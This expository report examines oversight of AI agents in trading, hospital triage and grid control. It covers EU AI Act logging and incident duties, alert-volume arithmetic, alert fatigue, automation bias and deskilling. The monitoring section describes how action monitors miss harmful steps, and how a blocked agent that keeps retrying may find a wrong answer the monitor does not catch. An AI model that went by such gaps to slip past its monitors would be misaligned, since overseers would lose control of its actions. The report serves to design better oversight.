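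Letting the agent act on its own would skip only the operator's approval, saving about a minute. But the utility would then depend entirely on the simulator and would need the inbound channel that the nine agencies advise against. As in triage, it makes sense to run the agent silently first and compare its proposals with what operators do. The utility could then let it act alone on a few small, reversible operations, such as moving a transformer's tap by one step within a narrow voltage range, with a limit on the number of steps per hour. Operators should keep control of line switching until the agent has handled many real overloads, including some with incomplete data.

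## What do laws and regulators require, and what can regulators see?

Trading rules, medical device law and grid security standards each cover part of what an agent does, and most of them predate such agents. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the same duties on logging, human oversight and incident reporting for all AI uses it classes as high-risk, whatever the sector. Most of those duties do not apply yet, and they will not cover all three example agents.

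### Which of the three agents are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, and EU product law already requires an outside body to assess that product, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Annex III unchanged but redefined "safety component".

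| Example agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Yes | Annex III lists emergency patient triage, and the agent is probably also a medical device |
| Grid, acting by itself | Probably, at a large utility | A malfunction could endanger people or property |
| Grid, advisory | Probably not | An operator decides, and other safeguards remain |
| Trading | No | Annex III covers credit scoring and some insurance pricing, but not trading |

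A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk class by showing that its system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that this exemption never applies to systems that profile people. EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's health as profiling, so even a triage agent that only advises nurses would probably be high-risk.

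The grid agent is harder to classify. Annex III, in the version published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covers safety components in the supply of electricity. Under the new definition, a safety component is either meant to prevent harm to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. An agent that opens switches by itself would probably meet the second test.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, places most advisory tools outside the high-risk class, including a system that warns the control room of a coming outage. The Commission reasons that the operator makes the decision, that the warning is only one of several safeguards, and that a false warning causes no outage. This reasoning overlooks the system's failure to warn when an outage is coming. FirstEnergy's alarm software also only informed operators, yet its failure contributed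 to the 2003 blackout.

The Commission's examples are also hard to tell apart. The Commission treats software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. The example grid agent could fit either description.

The draft guidelines behind these examples also limit the infrastructure rules to deployers that governments have designated as "critical entities" because they provide essential services, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission company but not at a small local one. Utilities don't have to tell suppliers that they have this status, so a supplier may learn only from a contract's terms that its product needs to comply.

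The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are neither final nor binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the drafts did not appear until May. The Commission has promised final versions by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

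### What the Act requires

Five duties matter most for monitoring.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life | Which fields to log |
| 14 | Provider, with the deployer | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | How quickly they must be able to stop it |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | How to detect later changes to the logs |
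| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale | What to measure and how often |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to a national authority | Near misses |

Under Article 12, logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article specifies minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that for other systems, the provider has to work out which data to log from its own risk assessment.

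The failed medication lookup in trace T-4471 surely counts as an event relevant to risk. But the Act doesn't name tool errors, and the provider has to decide in advance which events to log. It is less clear whether Article 12 requires a record of who delegated authority to the agent or who approved an action.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. This is a demanding reading of Article 12, which is short, but it is sound practical advice. For example, a log that shows only that nurse 112 changed the triage level doesn't show whether the nurse was supposed to check every patient or happened to notice this one.

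Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. It does not require a person to approve each action, so the grid agent that acts without such approval could be lawful. But people must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This supports the earlier suggestion that engineers plan where a switching sequence can stop.

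The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the five years that high-frequency traders keep order records. Companies must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but again the company makes that judgement first.

The Act also partly addresses the problem of rented models. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A hospital that turns a general-purpose assistant into a triage agent may itself become the provider, with all the duties in the table. The original supplier must then help, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

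### The delay

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The triage agent probably belongs to both groups. The amendment requires such a system to follow the assessment procedure for products but doesn't specify which start date applies, so the agent's provider would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

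The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. They have little effect for now because they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply.

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly on the grounds that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. When the Council adopted the amendment, Pala (2026) reported that industry and national governments also doubted that companies and regulators were ready. A company that had built its logging system in 2026 might have had to rebuild it once the standards appeared. The delay leaves the basic system of risk classes intact, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

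The main argument against the delay is that agents are changing fast. The delay for Annex III systems lasts 16 months, and the shift from reading to acting that Stein measured took about as long.

A second objection is that systems providers put on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a triage agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to other hospitals without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Until then, a provider could have a reason to keep an old model in service, because replacing it might count as a significant change.

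In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the amendment. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has gained time but kept most of the burden.

The case for delaying formal assessments is convincing because they need standards and trained assessors. The case is weaker for logging, and legislators could have let that duty start on time. The tools already exist, and a company needs no new standard to keep its existing logs for six months.

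### How far standards for logging have come

A company that follows an official European standard for the Act is presumed to comply with it. Without such a standard, the company has to show for itself that its logs are good enough. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on these standards since 2023 and missed their original deadline of April 2025. In 2025 the main candidates were still drafts. They included ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, and a European standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Late standards were still one of the legislators' reasons for the delay in July 2026.

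The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for plans to monitor AI systems after sale. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template instead. The first high-risk rules start three months after that deadline. Until the guidance is published, developers can use OpenTelemetry's field names, although those are also unfinished.

### The American approach

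The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. It relies on sector rules, including the market access rule for brokers, FDA and privacy rules for hospitals, and NERC's security standards for utilities. These rules have the advantage of already being in force, and specialists enforce them. Knight Capital paid its penalty under the market access rule, which applies equally to a person, a simple program and an agent.

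The disadvantage of the American approach is that a rule covers an agent only if the agent fits a category that regulators created for something else. An advisory grid tool outside a utility's protected zone, for example, may fit none of them. The EU's AI Act would probably not cover that tool either. The two systems differ most on a grid agent that acts rather than advises. The Act would cover it as an AI system, while the American standards would mainly cover the security of the computers it runs on.

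Some states have added rules for AI developers. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The law concerns catastrophic risks, so it would not require a hospital to report that its agent had under-triaged a few patients.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

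In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from four other countries advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet their guidance also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". The advice is not binding, and many organisations were already using agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks when it appeared.

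Some current uses on the grid come close to following this advice. California's agents review requested outages and leave the decision to people, although a missed conflict between two outages could still matter. The trading agents that private investors use don't follow it, since they spend real money without anyone approving each order. In hospitals, patient records are sensitive, so an agent that only summarises them goes against the second half of the advice, even if a doctor checks the summary carefully. Taken literally, the advice would rule out most medical uses of agents, including some that carry little risk.

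The guidance does not strictly keep to this limit. It recommends that a person approve high-stakes actions after several agents have agreed on them, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. It also recommends giving agents more independence in stages and withdrawing it after failures. The limit makes most sense as a starting point that an organisation should depart from only when it has evidence. For example, a utility has more reason to widen the role of an agent that has proposed good remedies for hundreds of real overloads than that of one it installed last week.

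The agencies also suggest that, at any level of risk, organisations first ask whether they need an agent, since they may be able to simplify a repetitive process or drop it, and that an agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move into riskier work by itself. For example, a tool that summarises maintenance reports should not gain permission to reschedule maintenance merely because it has access to the software used for both tasks.

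### Which failures must companies report?

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

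The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights; or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The man in trace T-4471 came to no harm because a nurse corrected his triage level, so the hospital would have nothing to report, even though the same fault could kill another patient. A six-hour blackout is serious but arguably not irreversible, so it would clearly be reportable only if it also caused injuries or major damage.

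Incident reports also go to different authorities. If a triage agent is a medical device, its provider reports deaths and injuries under device law, and only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. Incidents with the grid agent are reported to a national authority under the AI Act. The Act does not cover a trading agent's losses.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can compare some incident reports. Under the amended Article 75, it also supervises many systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and it receives their incident reports directly. But the amendment excludes regulated products and critical infrastructure, so national authorities are still the first to hear about incidents involving grid agents. They must notify the Commission, which could then look for patterns. Developers of the most capable models must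 also report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they rarely know what happened to a particular patient or power line.

### Could anyone see the same failure at many firms?

Suppose 20 hospitals each use a triage agent that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, five or more hospitals will have a failure on the same day about once in 2,000 years. If all 20 agents run on the same model and fail only when that model fails, all 20 will fail together about once every 100 days. Each hospital's failure rate is the same in both cases, so no hospital can tell from its own logs which case applies.

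Fallback plans usually depend on other organisations working normally. One hospital can borrow nurses from its neighbours or send ambulances to them, but 20 hospitals in the same region cannot all do so on the same evening. In a market, agents built on one model might misread a headline in the same way and sell the same shares at once. Each firm's order could be within its limits while the combined selling pushes the price down.

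| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own patients and traces | Whether other hospitals have the same problem |
| Supplier of the triage agent | Faults that its customers report | Faults in rival products that use the same model |
| Developer of the model | Requests, errors and model versions | What happened to the patients |
| Health regulator | Reported deaths and injuries | Near misses, and the model version involved |

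Financial authorities have done the most to fill this gap. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in 2024 that reliance on a few AI suppliers and on similar models could spread problems through the financial system. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this and lacked comparable data. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers made up 44% of the model providers named by firms in Britain, and 73% of the cloud providers. The survey predates most trading agents, so the figures for agents could differ considerably.

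The EU has gone further with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers on which many firms depend. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Firms must also report a major technology incident within 24 hours of learning of it and indicate whether it started at a supplier.

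A trading firm in the EU may therefore have to report an outage of its model within a day, although the AI Act does not class its agent as high-risk. But if the agent makes a bad decision because it misreads a headline while every system is working normally, the event may not count as a technology incident. The register would show only that several firms had the same supplier.

For infrastructure, RAND Europe and the UK AI Security Institute are developing a framework that could show such dependence before anything fails. It covers how much an organisation relies on AI, what makes that reliance fragile, and how well it has prepared for failure. Sources of fragility include dependence on a few vendors, loss of staff skills and failures that spread between connected systems. The researchers are using interviews, surveys and workshops with operators and regulators to study energy and water in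 detail, with additional work on food and telecommunications.

Such a framework might show that eight of ten regional utilities use the same model for the grid agent and that only two have practised working without it. A regulator could act on that shared weakness before any incident. But the framework is still in development and has no published results, and a survey of this kind would not alert the regulator when the weakness causes a failure.

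Incident reports could be more useful if they identified the model. A death reported to a health regulator, a loss reported to a financial supervisor and an outage reported to an energy regulator might all involve the same faulty version, but nobody could connect them without a common field for the developer, model and version. Deployers that keep the minimum record described earlier already have this information. Regulators would also have to share the reports with each other and accept reports of near misses, which are more common than deaths and so reveal a pattern sooner.

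Even good reports would arrive hours or days after the event. A developer that discovers a fault in a model version could act faster, because it can identify the customers using that version and could warn them within minutes. The written agreements under Article 25 would be a natural place for a duty to warn customers, but the Act does not explicitly require one.

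## Can people supervise agents at this speed and scale?

The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems. That power only helps if the person who holds it notices a problem in time and has few enough decisions to make that they can think about each one.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Someone can supervise an agent by approving each action before it takes effect, by watching the agent and interrupting it when necessary, or by reviewing its actions afterwards. An approver can prevent harm, but the agent can work no faster than the approver. If someone watches instead, the agent carries on unless they object, so any harmful action they miss goes ahead. A reviewer is too late to prevent harm but has time to check the facts and compare cases.

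| Example agent | Approve each action | Watch and interrupt | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Only settings outside the approved range | As a backup to automatic limits | All exceptions and a sample of the rest |
| Triage | Possible, but takes up much of the time the agent saves | Yes, if nurses check the patients as well as the screen | A sample, and every serious outcome |
| Grid | Yes, for line switching | For small, reversible steps | Every command |

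Suppose the trading agent changes its settings three times a minute. A trader who approved every change would have 20 seconds for each and make 1,440 decisions in an eight-hour day. Nobody can check a news story and a risk calculation at that pace.

In triage, nurses can approve every proposal the agent makes, but this takes up much of the time the agent is supposed to save. A nurse who assesses 12 patients an hour needs about eight hours and 20 minutes for the 100 patients who arrive in a day. If checking the agent's proposal takes two minutes per patient, checking all 100 takes three hours and 20 minutes, or 40% of that time. Checking only patients in triage levels 3 to 5 would reduce this by a fifth, because about 80% of patients are in those levels.

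Human approval suits the grid agent best because operators rarely have to switch lines to relieve an overload and usually have at least a minute to decide. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to support decisions in a real grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and lets them choose. Operators can also compare the plans, which makes them less likely to approve one hastily than if they saw only a single proposal.

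### Nine true alerts among 10,000 false ones

A supplier may have to monitor a million actions a day across the sites it serves, although none of the example agents takes that many at one site. If a triage agent takes ten actions per patient, 1,000 emergency departments with 100 arrivals a day each would generate a million actions a day.

Suppose ten of those actions are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions. Reviewers need three minutes per alert.

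true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

review time = 10,009 × 3 minutes ≈ 500 hours

The supplier would need about 63 people, each working eight hours a day with no breaks or days off. Each would review 160 alerts a day and see a genuine one about once every seven working days.

A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, because catching all ten harmful actions would add one true alert and leave the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 110,000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the same problem in teams that monitor company networks for cyberattacks. In one large security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. The share of genuine alerts in the example is about nine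 times higher, but the false ones would still overwhelm reviewers.

Such volumes are high even for security centres. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and near 1,000 at the largest centres, although some other reports give figures above 10,000.

Staged checks reduce the number of alerts. If a second check removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones, about 500 false and eight true alerts remain, which is enough work for three reviewers. However, the system then misses roughly one more harmful action per day.

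Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured error rates for a two-stage check of actions the company's coding agent is about to take. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With the second stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The table applies these rates to the same million actions.

| Check | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alerts | Reviewers needed |
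|---|---|---|---|
| Example monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 63 |
| Example monitor with a second check | 8.1 | 500 | 3 |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 9.3 | 85,000 | 531 |
| Anthropic's two stages | 8.3 | 4,000 | 25 |

The miss rates come from only 52 real harmful actions, so they are rough. Anthropic also avoids most human review by sending a blocked action back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The grid agent could work like this, because it can propose another remedy. This approach is less suitable for triage, where an agent that keeps trying until the monitor accepts its answer may find a wrong triage level that the monitor doesn't catch.

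Better ranking helps reviewers reach genuine alerts sooner, though it doesn't reduce the total number of alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that ranks security alerts by simple signs of risk, such as one computer triggering several kinds of alert within a short time. Across eight datasets, it ranked a genuine alert ahead of a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for sorting by severity. With 10,000 false alerts, the average genuine alert would have 800 false ones ahead of it instead of 2,800. At three minutes per alert, reviewers would reach it after 40 hours of combined work instead of 140.

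Some genuine alerts would still rank low on the list. The method also works partly because an attack tends to trigger several alerts, while one under-triaged patient may trigger only one.

### Alert fatigue

Sixty-three reviewers are enough only if they give the last alert of the day as much attention as the first, and experience in hospitals suggests that they won't. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to send 75% fewer alerts.

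The number of alerts seems to matter as well as their quality. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who got fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and the wards with more alerts may simply have been busier.

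*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that overriding an alert can be reasonable. The alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may already know about the problem. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a doctor who made no mistakes would override 92% of all alerts. How often staff also override the other 8% matters more, and the override rate alone doesn't measure that.

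Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

People caught just six of the commands that the automated check allowed, so adding a human approver to the check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

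Anthropic sells the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a grid operator who might cause a blackout would probably read requests more carefully. But low stakes don't explain why testers did so much worse after many requests.

Part of the problem is the approval requests that agents send. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not tell users what they needed to know. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

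*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how asking for more approvals can make a system less safe when the reviewer gets tired. A guard program sends actions to a simulated reviewer, who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the guard sent everything to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Both figures are high because the test used hard cases. The result also depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

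A company may not notice that its reviewers have reached this point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before reviewers miss a failure. Until then, the company's records would show that somebody had reviewed every alert on time.

### Automation bias

Even a rested reviewer may accept a computer's advice too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

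The group with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Evidence attached to an AI system's advice can make people more likely to accept the advice when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

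Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI's wrong answer came with a source that seemed to support it. They kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases with no such source, but in only eight of 23 with at least one. The difference is large, though it rests on 48 cases. A grid operator might likewise find a bad proposal harder to reject if it came with a genuine measurement that seemed to support it.

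Two pathology studies found lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which wrong AI advice caused an error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%.

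That second figure, the overall rate of harm, is low largely because the AI was usually right. It was wrong in only 120 of the observations, and pathologists followed it into error in a tenth of those. If an update made the AI less accurate, the pathologists might not correct enough of the additional errors to keep the rate low.

### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Someone who takes over from an agent has to be able to do its work. Some of the most direct evidence on whether that ability fades comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The two main studies have conflicting results.

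*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is worrying, although a change in the mix of patients or the season might explain some of it.

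Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but showed no significant gain or loss after it was removed.

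The Norwegian study is the stronger of the two because it followed the same doctors through planned phases, although a few did only a small number of procedures in the last phase. Its results suggest that a large, rapid loss of skill is less likely. But these doctors still performed every examination themselves. Nurses who leave whole triage conversations to an agent would get much less practice, and neither study tested anything similar.

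### Should a person always decide?

Many regulators and professionals want a person to make the final decision. NERC's advisory paper takes this position for the grid. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), a presentation by engineers from a US national laboratory and a Texas utility, also does so, reserving the final decision for NERC-certified operators.

The best evidence for this view is that people and AI often make different mistakes. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did much better with the AI than alone and rejected many of its wrong answers. People may also know something the agent doesn't, as the nurse in trace T-4471 did after examining the patient. A certified operator or licensed nurse can explain a decision afterwards and take responsibility for it.

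Critics reply that the person is often responsible without having control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The trader with 20 seconds per change would be in this position. The firm would have records of 1,440 approvals a day in the trader's name, and after a loss it could point to the one that caused it.

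*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at it. As an agent improves, its supervisors have fewer reasons to step in, so they practise less, pay less attention and are poorly prepared when a rare failure comes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the supervisor's approvals may later become training data. If a developer counts each approval as a success, training could favour confident, simplified summaries that tired people accept without checking. The risk is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

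Anthropic's experiment strongly supports the critics, at least where people approve routine actions one after another. Medical trials also suggest that adding a person does not always improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several in which doctors who used a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act requires providers to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. This safeguard looks weak, because the physicians in Pakistan had just completed a course on evaluating AI critically and the flawed advice still lowered their scores.

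Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. Their argument is convincing about workload but less so about lasting loss of skill, given the Norwegian results.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides specify what the person has to do. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people object when they have a whole plan to consider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites similar evidence that experienced users let agents do more without asking but also interrupt them more often.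 Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions that separate real from nominal oversight. The person must be able to change the outcome, have access to the relevant knowledge, have enough self-control to stay attentive, and intend to do the job properly. The trader can refuse a change but has no time to understand it, and FirstEnergy's operators had no working alarms in 2003, though they had authority over their grid. If a company can't meet these conditions, it should not count the person as a safeguard, and whoever decided to deploy the agent should be responsible for its actions.

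### What helps

The most direct remedy is to send fewer, clearer alerts. People can miss a warning that doesn't look like one, as with the 97 emails left unread at Knight Capital. An alert should describe the effect of an action as well as the command. A grid operator learns more from "If line D fails after this, line C will be 40 MW over its limit" than from "Open line B." Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

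*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a clearer warning in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Half of the recommendations they could consult contained serious errors. One group also saw the AI's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. A green light on a wrong answer might do harm, as a convincing source did in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

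Staff also need regular practice with the agent switched off, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to preserve expertise. A hospital could have its nurses do triage without the agent for one shift every two weeks and compare their speed and accuracy over time. These shifts would also show whether the fallback works. The conflicting colonoscopy results leave it unclear how much practice people need, so it is safer to measure whether they are getting enough.

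The supplier can test reviewers by planting errors in their queues. By the arithmetic above, each reviewer sees a genuine alert only about once every seven working days, so it would take months to find out whether they recognise one. Planting two realistic false records a day in each queue would give the supplier 40 test cases per reviewer after 20 working days, and checking them would take each reviewer six minutes a day. A reviewer who catches 36 of them is doing well, while one who catches 20 may need a break or a different task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such data to judge staff performance, which would give reviewers a reason to flag everything.

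People must also be able to stop an agent without being punished if the alarm is false. In the earlier trading example, a 1% chance of a real failure was enough to justify a stop, so about 99 of 100 stops made at that probability would prove unnecessary. A trader who loses part of a bonus for each false alarm will wait for much stronger evidence. The firm should judge each stop by what the trader knew at the time, and also give the authority to stop the agent to someone whose pay doesn't depend on its profits.

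Finally, reviewers have to know the field. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer must decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study in which, when the AI was wrong, novices were right only 19.8% of the time. Experts did better, but were still right only 45.5% of the time.

Such people are scarce, and the work may lead them to quit. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among security centre staff. The 63 reviewers in the example would have to be experienced triage nurses, whom emergency departments also need at the bedside.

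## Why is the infrastructure hard to install and pay for?

A company with enough qualified reviewers still has to give them complete records. Some of the data comes from equipment installed long before anyone planned to use AI, and some belongs to suppliers who have no duty to share it.

### Old equipment and separated networks

After the 2025 blackout, the Spanish government's committee found that some companies lacked the equipment to supply detailed data. According to guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, many operators rely on older devices without standard data formats or much computing power, and suppliers often use proprietary protocols.

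A utility can often keep the old device and add a converter beside it. The converter reads the device's signals, adds accurate timestamps and translates them into a common format. It can't recover anything the device never measured, and the connection may also be too slow. A link that carries 9,600 bits per second takes about 70 minutes to send a 5 MB recording of a fault. The utility can store recordings on site and send only a short summary until an investigator asks for more.

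Hospitals have similar trouble with old software. If the queue system has no field for a trace number, the hospital can keep a separate table that matches the system's entry numbers to traces.

Utilities also separate their control networks from their office networks, so the grid agent's trace may be on one side and the log of switching commands on the other. The agencies recommend pushing copies of the data out of the control network through one-way links and audited staging areas, where the data waits before it moves on. Software on the office side can then join the trace with the command log by trace number.

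Sending logs through a one-way link to a monitor on the office side has two limits. Logging can use bandwidth that control messages need, and the agencies' worked example of a maintenance tool caps data collection at 80% of the network's bandwidth. The monitor also can't send a stop command back through the link, so an agent that sends commands needs a kill switch inside the control network, or someone has to phone an operator there to stop it.

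### Records that belong to someone else

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. The bank may be willing to pay for complete logs, but the data is spread across several companies that don't share it.

Trace T-4471 could be divided in the same way. The model's developer might have the exact model version, the triage software's supplier might have the prompt and the failed lookup, and the hospital might have only the final triage level and the nurse's correction. Even if each organization's log were perfect, none could explain the error alone. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for traces that covers the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. The organizations also need to pass the same trace number with each request.

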